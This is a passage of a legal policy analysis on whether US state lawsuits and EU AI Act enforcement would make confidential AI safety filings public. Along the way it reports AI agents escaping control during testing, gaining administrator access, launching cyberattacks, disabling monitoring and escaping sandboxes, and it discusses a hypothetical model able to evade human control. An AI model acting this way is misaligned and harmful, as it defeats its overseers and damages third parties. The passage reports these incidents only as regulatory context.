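The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to work out which of their models qualify for the transition period that runs until August 2027, and to record their reasons. Developers replace their most capable models so often that few of those causing concern in 2026 are old enough to qualify.

### The invented case in the EU

If the developer had put the model on the EU market before August 2025, the six-week lapse in February and March 2027 would fall within the transition period, and the Commission could not fine the developer for failing to manage the risk. The rest of this example assumes a newer model.

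In version (a), the developer tells the AI Office that its monitoring was off. The developer has broken a promise in its Model Report, but the Code of Practice is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself a ground for a fine. To impose one, the Commission would have to prove that switching off the monitoring was a failure to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55, and that the developer was at least negligent. The developer could reply that the lapse affected only staff in California and New York and created no risk at EU level. The AI Office would most likely begin by asking the developer how the lapse happened. If the Commission did impose a fine, it could take the honest admission into account, though Article 101 does not list admission among the factors that reduce a fine.

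In version (b), the developer claims that monitoring was on throughout. Because it volunteered this claim, it could argue that the rule on false information does not apply. If the AI Office became suspicious, it could formally request the monitoring logs for those six weeks. The developer would then have to reveal the gap or lie again, this time in answer to a binding request. The Commission would have until March 2032 to fine the developer for the lapse itself, or longer if it took any investigative step before then.

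The EU system is weakest in version (c). The Act has no equivalent of the states' quarterly summaries, so the AI Office would not notice that anything was missing. The developer might have promised under the Code to update its Model Report, but it is debatable whether a six-week lapse required an update. Unless the Commission asks a question and the developer ignores it, the developer's silence is unlikely to lead to a fine.

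In version (d), where the developer honestly reports a grave risk, neither state's new AI law provides a remedy. The Commission could demand the test results behind the report and then conduct its own evaluation of the model, without accusing the developer of anything. If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could request stronger safeguards, make safeguards the developer had offered binding, or request that the developer withdraw the model from the EU market. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

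An emergency ban would be harder to justify, because it requires an apparent infringement and the developer has followed its own framework. But following a framework does not by itself satisfy Article 55, which requires the developer to mitigate systemic risks. If the developer knows that its model could kill thousands of people and keeps selling it without adequate safeguards, the Commission could make a good case that the developer has infringed the Act.

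Withdrawing the model from Europe would not stop the developer's staff in California and New York from using it, and that internal use might be the source of the danger. The Commission could instead request mitigation that covers internal use, arguing that a model that escaped in California could cause deaths in Europe. The developer would probably object that the EU has no authority over research in American offices.

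## Would a state lawsuit make confidential safety information public?

A state lawsuit would make some confidential safety information public, mainly the facts the Attorney General needs to prove the case. The exemptions that keep safety filings confidential apply to government offices, not courts. Court records in California and New York are open unless a judge finds a good reason to seal them. But most of the evidence in a lawsuit is exchanged only between the lawyers, and a settlement can end the case before a judge sees that evidence.

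California's suit against OpenAI has so far revealed one clearly new safety fact: the company lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

The table follows a document through a state case and gives the usual rule at each stage.

| Stage | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A state office holds the filing | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
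| The Attorney General obtains it by subpoena | Officials may not reveal private business information, but may present it to a court | No similar ban in the main investigative statute |
| The Attorney General quotes it in a complaint | Public, unless redacted | Public, unless redacted |
| The parties exchange it in discovery | Private | Private |
| A party files it with a motion or uses it at trial | Public, unless a judge makes five findings | Public, unless a judge finds good cause in writing |
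| The parties settle | Terms usually public | Terms usually public, often with the state's findings |

### While a state office holds the filing

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so a journalist who asks OES for one can expect a refusal. The exemption should still apply if OES sends an incident report to the Attorney General, because it covers the report itself, whichever agency holds it.

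The protection is less certain if the report goes to California's Legislature or the federal government. The text of SB 53 in AGORA allows this but exempts the reports only from the Public Records Act. That exemption would not apply to requests to the Legislature, which come under a separate open-records law, or to requests to federal agencies, which come under the Freedom of Information Act. Both laws have their own exemptions, including one for trade secrets in the federal law, so a report would not necessarily become public.

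Neither state's public-records exemption binds a court. California's Public Records Act does not cover the courts, and it preserves litigants' right to demand evidence. In *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), an appeals court held that an exemption from the Act does not by itself protect a document from discovery. New York's highest court similarly held in *Cirale* (1974) that an agency can withhold confidential information from a lawsuit only if disclosure would harm the public interest.

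This could also matter in private lawsuits, such as the one four nonprofits brought against OpenAI and other developers in November. If the nonprofits demanded an internal-use summary from OES, the office could argue that it received the summary in confidence. A California judge would then usually weigh the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. But the nonprofits could avoid that argument by asking the developer for its own copy.

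### Documents obtained by subpoena

Section 11183 of California's Government Code makes it a misdemeanour for an official to disclose information about a company's private business obtained through the state's investigative powers, unless an exception applies. One exception allows officials to share the information with prosecutors and other enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential. Another allows them to present it to a court.

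The Attorney General therefore cannot post a company's subpoena answers on his website or give them to a reporter, but he can quote them in a lawsuit. The exception for courts does not require him to file them under seal.

Members of the public cannot easily get around this rule with a records request. The Public Records Act exempts the Attorney General's investigation files, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that this exemption continues after an investigation ends. If the state investigates a developer and decides not to sue, the public may never see the evidence.

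The Attorney General can choose to reveal that an investigation exists. Bonta announced his subpoena of OpenAI the day after serving it, in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But during an earlier investigation into OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, his office would not confirm whether OpenAI had answered a letter from the office, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025).

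New York's Attorney General would probably investigate a developer under Executive Law section 63(12), which contains no ban on disclosure like the one in section 11183. She can refuse a public-records request if disclosure would interfere with an investigation or a court case, but that reason becomes weaker once the case is over. A developer that wants lasting secrecy would be wise to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before handing over documents.

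### What did the OpenAI complaint disclose?

The complaint against OpenAI is the first real test of these rules for a frontier developer. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the summer's cyberattacks.

The main new fact, reported by NPR, is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

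#### What does the number mean?

In the complaint, the California Department of Justice describes these as times when OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents" during testing. Bonta used broader terms in public. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard.

Losing control of an agent is not necessarily a cyberattack. An agent might visit a website it had no permission to use and do no damage. IBTimes UK points out that the number is OpenAI's own count and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Without a list of the incidents, or OpenAI's definition of losing control, the public cannot tell how serious most of them were.

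#### What was already public?

Bonta seems to have taken much of the rest of the case from public sources. NPR reported that he drew on OpenAI's disclosures, among other reports. The complaint covers the Hugging Face attack, agents that obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's internal systems, and an intrusion into Australian government websites in June. Bonta also cites OpenAI's public report in October that its agents could disable monitoring.

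The complaint describes the blog posts and redacted communications that OpenAI sent in response to the subpoenas. Investigators do not normally publish that kind of detail about an investigation while they are still asking for documents.

Reuters reported that on 16 September, two months before the state sued, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents that said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The state's complaint still gave a higher count of incidents than OpenAI had published. OpenAI may have been reviewing some of the incidents, or may have thought them too minor to announce.

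#### Did the number come from an SB 53 filing?

The figure in the complaint most likely came from the state's investigation, through a subpoena answer, a briefing or some other exchange with the state's lawyers, rather than from an SB 53 filing. The complaint describes it as an admission to the Attorney General's office, whereas developers send their SB 53 incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53 or OES.

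If OpenAI gave the number in response to a subpoena, section 11183 might have prevented Bonta from simply announcing it, but he could still put it in a complaint. If OpenAI volunteered it in a briefing, the section may not have applied, because it covers information that officials obtain with their formal powers.

#### What was redacted?

The complaint's introduction contains no redactions, and press reports do not mention any elsewhere in the document. They describe only redactions that OpenAI made to the communications it gave the state. Bonta says the company had given him very little information, so he may have had little to redact.

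The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had not answered the state's "detailed questions". The state cannot disclose documents it has not obtained, so the most informative ones may appear later in the case, if at all.

### Redacted complaints against Meta and TikTok

State lawsuits against social media companies show how information can become public after a complaint is filed. Those states had obtained many internal documents before filing, so their complaints contained more confidential information than Bonta's complaint against OpenAI appears to.

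Thirty-three states, including California and New York, sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. Much of the complaint was blacked out because it quoted internal documents that Meta considered confidential.

A largely unredacted version became public about a month later. It alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of their accounts.

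The TikTok cases show that a state lawsuit can also make confidential information public more slowly, or by accident. Utah sued TikTok in June 2024 over its livestreaming feature, with much of the complaint redacted. A less redacted version became public in January 2025, after a judge rejected TikTok's objections. It described an internal investigation that found hundreds of thousands of users aged 13 to 15 had got around the feature's age limit.

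In October 2024, Kentucky published a separate complaint with faulty redactions. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the hidden text by copying it into another document. It included TikTok's estimate that people formed a habit of using the app after watching 260 videos. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the state's request, but the press had already published the details. TikTok said the news coverage quoted its documents misleadingly.

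These precedents suggest that a redacted count or internal finding has a good chance of becoming public within months. They are less useful for predicting whether a description of how an AI agent escaped from a sandbox would become public, because that description could help someone carry out an attack. Evidence about children's use of an app may embarrass the company, but it does not create that risk.

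The redacted parts of a complaint don't always become public quickly. In *Mercury Interactive v. Klein* (2007), a California appeals court held that attaching discovery documents to a complaint, or quoting them there, did not give the public a presumptive right to see them. That right depended on whether a party had used the documents at trial or submitted them as a basis for a judge's decision. A developer could make a similar argument about subpoenaed documents, but the argument would be weaker once a judge had relied on them.

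### Evidence exchanged in discovery

The state will probably learn far more from discovery than the public will. The parties exchange documents directly and do not normally file them with the court. In both states, a judge can also issue a protective order that limits who may read the documents.

In a case against a frontier developer, a protective order might allow only the lawyers and approved experts to read the most sensitive documents. They might have to inspect some of those documents on the developer's computers. Bonta's lawyers could therefore learn exactly how OpenAI's agents escaped without being allowed to tell the public.

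The evidence might include many automated warnings. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models during tests. Those systems' records could show when a warning first appeared and whether an employee read it.

#### Trade secrets

A California company can refuse to hand over a trade secret in discovery unless refusing would conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. An appeals court explained how to apply this rule in *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a case about a tyre's rubber formulas. The company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other party must then show that it needs the information to prove its case. If the other party shows this, the company can still argue that a protective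 order would not keep the secret safe.

A developer would have a strong claim to withhold its training methods in a case about only a missing summary, but a much weaker claim to withhold its monitoring logs in a case about whether monitoring was on, because the logs may be the best evidence available.

The amount of computing power used for training would be harder to withhold, because in an SB 53 case the Attorney General must prove that the company passed the Act's threshold. The parties could avoid disclosing the exact amount by agreeing that the model exceeded the threshold.

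### Motions and trial

A document is much more likely to become public when a party asks a judge to rely on it. For example, if a developer asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, the state might file the developer's internal emails to show that a trial is needed. The public can then normally read the emails, unless the developer persuades the judge to seal them.

#### California's sealing test

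California's rule comes from *NBC Subsidiary v. Superior Court* (1999), in which the state's Supreme Court held that the public has a constitutional right to attend ordinary civil trials and that a judge needs strong reasons to close one. The trial judge in Sondra Locke's lawsuit against Clint Eastwood had excluded the press and the public from parts of the trial that the jury did not attend.

Rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court applies the same approach to documents. A judge can seal a document only after finding that:

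- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access;
- that interest supports sealing the document;
- there is a substantial probability that openness would harm the interest;
- the sealing order is narrowly tailored;
- no less restrictive method would protect the interest.

Suppose the state files a 30-page OpenAI report that gives the date of each loss of control and describes one security flaw the company has not fixed. The description of the flaw probably meets the test, because hackers could use it to attack the company, but the dates probably do not. A judge would therefore probably black out the description and release the rest.

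Under Rule 2.551, a judge cannot seal the report solely because the developer and the state agree to keep it secret. If the state files a discovery document that the developer has marked confidential, the developer normally has ten days after receiving notice to ask the judge to seal it. If the developer misses the deadline without getting an extension, the clerk places the document in the public file. Journalists and other members of the public can ask a judge to unseal a document later, for example after the developer has fixed a security flaw.

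These rules do not apply to documents filed only for a discovery dispute. If Bonta asked a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more logs, the usual presumption of public access would not apply to the exhibits filed with that request.

#### Are SB 53 filings a special case?

A developer might argue that the sealing test does not apply to its SB 53 filings. Rule 2.550 excludes records that a court must keep confidential by law, and SB 53 requires OES to restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

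The state would reply that this duty applies to OES, not the courts. SB 53's public-records exemption does not help the developer much either, because it does not make disclosure unlawful. A court would probably apply the ordinary test.

The Legislature's reasons for the exemption would still help the developer meet that test. Legislators wrote that these filings "may contain" dangerous information, and a judge would probably take this seriously when deciding whether to seal a description of a dangerous ability. But because they wrote only "may", the judge would still have to decide which parts of a filing are actually dangerous, and it would be difficult to justify sealing a whole summary because one paragraph could help an attacker.

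A developer also cannot expect a court to seal information that the developer has already revealed. In a 2002 case, an appeals court upheld an order unsealing sales scripts that staff at the credit-card company Providian had been reading to customers over the telephone. OpenAI would face a similar problem if it tried to seal details of the Hugging Face attack that it has published in its technical report.

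#### New York's test

New York's test is simpler and gives judges more discretion. Under the state's trial-court rules (22 NYCRR 216.1), a judge must make a written finding of "good cause" before sealing a court record, and must consider the public's interests as well as the parties'. Documents that the parties exchange but do not file remain subject to any protective order.

In *Mosallem v. Berenson* (2010), a New York appeals court held that embarrassment, damage to a company's reputation and a general wish for privacy are not good cause for sealing court records. Trade secrets can justify sealing, and a judge would almost certainly treat a real threat to public safety as good cause.

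New York's Attorney General has published evidence from an investigation this way before. Her 2022 complaint against Donald Trump and his company ran to more than 200 pages and quoted extensively from internal records and sworn testimony.

#### Evidence in open court

Witnesses normally testify in public, and a judge who wants to close the courtroom must meet the standard in *NBC Subsidiary*. The judge would probably try a less restrictive measure first, such as having a witness refer to a secret document by page number instead of reading it aloud.

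A judge, not a jury, will probably decide the case against OpenAI. In *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that parties have no right to a jury when the government sues for penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. If either party asks, the judge must explain the factual and legal basis for the decision in writing. The public could learn more from that explanation than from a jury's verdict, and the judge could discuss secret evidence in general terms or black out passages.

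### Settlements

A settlement could end the case before much of this evidence becomes public. Myrow notes that court cases can reveal what technology companies do in private, but only if the cases do not settle before trial.

When California settles a consumer-protection case, the parties usually ask a judge to approve an agreed judgment. The public can read its terms, such as the penalty and the safeguards the company has promised. But the judgment often contains few facts about what the company did wrong, and the company usually admits nothing. Discovery documents that neither party filed would remain private.

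A settlement can also create new confidential documents. It might require OpenAI to hire an outside expert to inspect its test environments and to send the expert's reports to the Attorney General. The public would know about the inspections but might not see the results unless the settlement required OpenAI to publish them.

New York's settlements tend to be more informative. The Attorney General can accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a formal promise to stop illegal conduct, instead of suing. Her office generally publishes these assurances, which often contain several pages of findings that the company neither admits nor denies.

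One example is her 2022 settlement with Zoetop, the owner of the clothing retailer Shein, over a data breach. She found that hackers had stolen the login details of 39 million Shein accounts, although the company had publicly said that only 6.42 million customers were affected. The settlement disclosed the real number and described the company's security failures in general terms, without publishing any customer's password. A settlement over a false RAISE Act filing could similarly reveal what the company told the state and what actually happened.

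### Which information is likely to come out?

The table shows the most likely result for each kind of information if a case reaches a major motion or trial.

| Information | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number and dates of incidents | Public | They seldom help an attacker, and the state often needs them to prove a violation |
| A false statement or broken promise | Public | It is the subject of the case |
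| Internal warnings that managers ignored | Mostly public | Embarrassment does not justify sealing |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Partly public | A judge can release the conclusion and seal the method |
| Unfixed security flaws and ways around safeguards | Sealed | Attackers could use them |
| Training methods and model weights | Sealed or never filed | They are valuable secrets, and the state rarely needs them |

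Internal warnings may be the hardest to redact, because one email can contain both evidence of carelessness and dangerous technical detail. An engineer might warn managers that agents can escape from a sandbox and explain how. A judge could release the warning, its date and the names of the managers who received it, but seal the explanation. The public would then learn that managers knew of the problem, but would be unable to assess for itself how easy the escape was.

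### What will the annual state reports show?

The two states will also publish some information without a lawsuit, in yearly reports starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's OES report on critical safety incidents will go to the Legislature and Governor, and SB 53's public-records exemption does not cover it.

OES must anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it received two reports in 2026, it might publish little more than that number.

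Even an accurate number could mislead readers who don't know how narrowly SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. OpenAI's total of more than 80 losses of control includes some that probably fell outside that definition, so OES could correctly report no incidents for a year in which one developer lost control of its agents dozens of times.

California's Attorney General must also protect employees' confidentiality in his own report on their disclosures. That may prevent him from describing a concern that only a few people in a company could have known about.

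New York's report will go to the Governor and the Legislature, and may recommend changes to the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The limits on what the report can contain are almost the same as California's.

None of these reports has to cover internal-use summaries, and OES does not have to publish how many it received, whether any were late, or whether any described a serious danger. The public could therefore read every annual report without learning anything about the risks developers have found while using their models internally.

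### The invented case in court

In version (a), where the developer admits that its monitoring was off for six weeks, a lawsuit would almost certainly make the lapse public. The Attorney General would have to identify the promise the developer broke and the dates of the breach. He might quote the admission from the confidential summary, and the developer would struggle to show that disclosing it would endanger anyone, because the lapse had already ended.

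In version (b), the false statement would probably also become public, because the Attorney General would have to tell the court what the developer claimed and why it was untrue. The rest of the summary could stay sealed if it described weaknesses in the monitoring system. In version (c), the state could reveal that a summary was missing without disclosing anything sensitive, but the public would learn of the lapse only if investigators discovered it.

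In version (d), neither state could sue under its new AI law, so the developer's finding that its model could evade human control would not appear in a complaint under those laws. The annual reports do not have to mention it either. The public would probably not learn about the danger from the state unless the developer or an employee disclosed it, or the Attorney General sued under an older law such as public nuisance.

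## Would an EU enforcement decision make confidential safety information public?

If the European Commission fined a developer, the public would probably learn what the developer had done wrong, but perhaps not for months. The Commission would first ask the developer which parts of the decision were secret, then choose what to publish.

The AI Act does not expressly require the Commission to publish fines, requested measures or binding commitments, but EU case law allows it to. The best guide to what might happen is the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X, which a committee of the US Congress published nearly four months before the Commission did.

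### What must the Commission keep secret?

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act expressly covers trade secrets and source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). The Act's introduction adds other interests, including public and national security (European Commission, *Recital 167*). A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could therefore be confidential even if it had no commercial value.

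Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids individual EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, from disclosing information covered by "professional secrecy", especially information about companies. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must obey the same rule.

These duties do not make everything in a filing secret. In *Bank Austria* (2006), a case about a cartel of Austrian banks, an EU court held that information is a professional secret only if it meets three conditions:

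- only a limited number of people know it;
- disclosing it could seriously harm the person who provided it, or someone else;
- the interest that disclosure would harm objectively deserves protection.

The dates when a developer's monitoring was off might meet the first two conditions, since few people would know them and disclosure could drive away customers. They would probably fail the third, because the court held that a company fined for breaking competition law has no interest worth protecting in hiding the details of what it did.

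Article 78 also leaves the authorities free to issue warnings. If a model posed an immediate danger, the Commission could warn the public without waiting to impose a fine, as long as it left out details that would help an attacker.

### Who can see the Commission's file?

Article 8 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives a developer facing a fine the right to see the evidence against it. Journalists do not have this right, and neither do companies that complained about the developer.

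The developer must wait for the Commission's preliminary findings before it can ask for the documents they mention, with other people's secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file, normally without redactions. They may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the same confidentiality terms.

These advisers have one week to request a version of a document that the developer itself can read. The Commission will agree only if the developer cannot properly defend itself without that version. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the advisers too, if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its value to the defence. The internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel remain inaccessible, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

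These limits mainly protect others, because the developer already has its own safety reports. The file might contain a rival's account of how its agents escaped from a test, or a complaint from a customer that fears losing access to the model. The developer may use such documents only in the Commission's case and related legal proceedings, so it cannot give them to the press.

The Digital Services Act has almost the same rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes how they worked in the X case. X's outside advisers had five working days in a "data room" containing about 3,800 documents. The advisers read the documents on four offline laptops with officials present. X complained that most of the documents were not confidential and that it should have received them directly.

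The Commission replied that the advisers could have asked for more time and that only five documents had any redactions. It also pointed out that in competition cases even a company's outside advisers cannot see confidential documents. It eventually gave X direct access to 33 more documents. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, expect EU judges to rule on these limits. The ruling would probably affect AI cases too.

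### How does a developer protect its secrets?

Under Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission can require a developer to do the following by a deadline:

- identify the passages it considers confidential, and whose secrets they contain;
- justify each claim;
- supply a non-confidential version, with a short description of each redaction.

If the developer does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that marks every page "confidential" without explaining why could therefore lose protection even for the pages that deserve it.

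The Commission can also reject a confidentiality claim because the information is not secret, or because an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. It must tell the developer what it intends to disclose and allow one week for objections. If the developer objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and release the information at least a week after notifying the developer.

The developer can use that week to ask an EU court to block the release. In *Pilkington* (2013), a case about a car-glass cartel, EU judges suspended publication of the disputed passages while the case continued, because winning would have been of little use to the company once its secrets were public.

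Article 9's general ban on disclosure covers only information the Commission obtains for formal fining proceedings. Read literally, it does not cover a Model Report the developer filed when it launched the model, or an answer to an information request sent before the proceedings began. Article 78 still protects those documents. The Commission would also be wise to give the developer the usual notice, because the Court of Justice held in *AKZO* (1986) that a company must have a chance to go to court before the Commission discloses an alleged business secret.

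### Does the Commission have to publish its decisions?

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 does not expressly require the Commission to publish its enforcement decisions against developers of general-purpose models. Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, about fines "as appropriate". The Implementing Regulation has no article on publication either.

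Two other EU laws are clearer. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest technology platforms, both require the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions. The published version must name the parties and give the decision's main content, including any penalty, but must protect confidential information.

| Commission decision | AI Act | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
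|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | No express duty to publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Binding commitments | No express duty to publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Interim measure | No express duty to publish | Must publish | Must publish |
| Information request | No express duty to publish | No express duty to publish | No express duty to publish |

A developer might argue that EU legislators deliberately left a duty to publish enforcement decisions out of the AI Act, since the Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the Commission notifies that company, even if the decision is not published.

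The Commission may still have the power to publish a decision, even without a duty to do so. Article 9(3) of the Implementing Regulation suggests that the Commission expects to publish, because it lets the Commission ask people to identify "any part of a Commission decision" that contains their secrets. Asking would have little purpose if only the developer were going to read the decision. The clause is not conclusive, though, because the Commission might also want a redacted version for a company that had complained.

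#### What do the competition cases add?

*Bank Austria* provides stronger support. The publication rule in the banks' competition case mentioned only the "main content" of a decision, and Bank Austria argued that the Commission could not publish more than that. The court disagreed, holding that EU institutions may generally publish their own decisions unless a rule, such as the duty of professional secrecy, prevents it.

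That reasoning rests on the general principle that EU institutions should act openly, so it should apply to the AI Act. The Commission could publish a fine against a developer and explain the violation in detail.

The judgment is less helpful for a requested measure when the developer has not broken the law, because the court was dealing with companies that had committed an offence. A developer that honestly reported a dangerous ability and then withdrew its model would have a better reason to keep its test results private.

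*Evonik Degussa* (2017) concerned a chemical company that had confessed to a cartel in return for leniency. The Commission published one version of its decision and later proposed a fuller one that quoted information from the company. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could, after removing secrets, quote documents the company had submitted to support its confession, but could never quote the confession itself.

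A developer that admitted a lapse in its Model Report might ask for the same protection. It would probably fail, because the ban on quoting confessions protects the EU's leniency programme for cartels, and the AI Act has no such programme.

The Court also presumed that a company's commercial information is no longer secret after five years, unless the company shows that the information is still important to its business. This presumption would help the Commission publish old details about a model the developer has stopped selling, but it would not justify releasing a method for making a biological weapon, which could be just as dangerous after five years.

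#### What is the Commission likely to do?

The Commission would probably announce a large fine immediately and publish a redacted decision later. It also tends to announce companies' commitments. For example, the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promises to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report content and complain about decisions.

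A developer's commitments could reveal a problem even if the announcement did not describe one. If a company promised to keep its agents off the internet during tests, readers would suspect that some had gained access to it in earlier tests.

Smaller steps, such as the information requests that the Commission sent in August, are easier to keep quiet.

### Can members of the public ask for the file?

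Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if releasing it would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

In *EnBW* (2014), a German energy company asked for the Commission's file on a cartel that made electrical switchgear. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume, without examining each document, that disclosing documents from a cartel file would cause such harm. Anyone seeking a document can try to show that the presumption does not apply to it, or that the public interest requires its release.

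The presumption would probably also apply to an AI Act fining case. The Court relied partly on the strict rules about who may see a competition file, since those rules would be pointless if anyone could get the same documents through a public request. Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation has similarly strict rules.

A person seeking safety information could argue that people need to know about a model that might kill them, which is a stronger public interest than most cartel cases involve. But the Commission could rely instead on the public security exception, which has no public-interest override and would be easier to use for more dangerous information.

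#### Reports outside a formal case

It is less clear whether the presumption covers a report that a company files routinely. The closest example is X's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which the Commission received in September 2023. When someone requested the assessment, the Commission claimed it could presume such reports were confidential.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed. In *Ombudswoman regrets Commission’s handling of access request for X’s assessment* (2026), she found maladministration because the Commission had refused to assess the report for release. She reasoned that, under the law, the report was meant to become public eventually, so the Commission could withhold only the sensitive parts. She also rejected the Commission's claim that it could not judge for itself which information was commercially sensitive.

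Her findings do not bind the Commission, which did not follow her recommendation. They would also be harder to apply to a Model Report. Developers that signed the Code of Practice promised to publish summaries of these reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so nobody can assume that the full report will eventually become public.

Even so, a request for a Model Report is more likely to succeed than a request for an entire investigation file. The Commission might have to explain which parts of the report were sensitive and release the rest.

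### What happened to the X decision?

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate database of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X but the EU Is Afraid* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Commission issued a press release that day but did not publish the decision.

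On 7 January 2026 Joseph McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, formally asked the Commission for the text of its decision to fine X. The Commission's first deadline was 28 January, according to the exchange in *Decision to impose fine on X* (McNamee, 2026). Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee put the decision online the same day. The Commission later extended its deadline to 16 March.

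#### Did the House committee release the full text?

MLex's *Reasons for EU’s €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026) confirms that the 183-page decision had not been public before the US House Judiciary Committee published it. The committee said it had obtained the decision by subpoena, in a post included in Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

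But the committee's copy was not quite the full text. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe it as "inconsistently redacted". Its cover still carried the Commission's "SENSITIVE" label and instructions to store the document securely and shred any copies.

X is the most likely source, because the Commission had sent it the decision. The committee had also been issuing subpoenas to large technology companies since February 2025, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). A Commission spokesperson seemed to assume that X was responsible when he declined to comment on "a company's decision to publish our decision that concerns them", as quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix's *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (2026).

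#### Why did the Commission take so long?

The spokesperson told Jahangir and Hendrix that the Commission publishes all its decisions, but only after checking them for confidential information. The Commission gave EU DisinfoLab another reason, writing that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate with the Commission". Alaphilippe, the group's executive director, criticised this as a sign that the Commission was afraid of upsetting the companies it regulates.

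The Commission published its own version only in May, five and a half months after the fine. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reported on 22 May that the published version ran to 181 pages. The Digital Services Act requires publication but sets no deadline.

#### What did the text reveal?

The press release had already announced the violations, but the decision gave the public far more evidence of them. For example, Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* notes that X approved no researcher's application for data before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by that May. A decision against an AI developer could similarly reveal how often monitoring had failed and how the company responded.

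A decision about a frontier model might also contain much more dangerous material than the X decision, which covered X's handling of advertisements and researchers. For example, it might explain how the model evades its safeguards, which could help someone build a weapon. The Commission would need to remove those passages carefully, and its review could take longer.

The House committee's release is a particular concern for OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers. Article 78 does not bind the US Congress or stop a developer from releasing its own information. A congressional committee could demand a company's correspondence with the AI Office and publish it for political reasons before the Commission decided what was safe to release.

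After fining X, the Commission continued to disclose details of the case. In July 2026 it announced that it had accepted X's plan to fix its advertising database and give researchers better access to data. It also disclosed that an EU advisory board had found the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. If the Commission treated an AI developer the same way, the public could learn that experts doubted the developer's proposed safeguards.

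### What would an appeal reveal?

If a developer challenged a fine in the EU's General Court, the court would publish a notice in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, naming the parties and summarising the developer's arguments.

X, its parent company and Elon Musk filed three cases on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The notice for one of them, EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), appeared eleven weeks later. It is less than two pages long and lists eight legal arguments, including a complaint about access to the Commission's file, but includes almost none of the evidence.

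The court does not normally publish the parties' written arguments or exhibits. Hearings are usually public, and the judgment explains the facts the judges relied on, but a developer can ask the court to omit confidential details. A judgment may also take years, so an appeal would probably add less to public knowledge about the safety failure than the Commission's decision, unless the Commission had kept that decision secret.

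### What would a withdrawal reveal?

If a developer withdrew a widely used model from the EU, its customers would know which model had gone, when, and that people elsewhere could still use it. Businesses that had built products on the model would need a replacement and would probably demand an explanation.

They might not get one, and it would not be obvious that the Commission had asked for the withdrawal. Technology companies sometimes keep products out of Europe for commercial or legal reasons. In 2024 Meta said it would not release one of its AI models there because EU regulation was too unpredictable.

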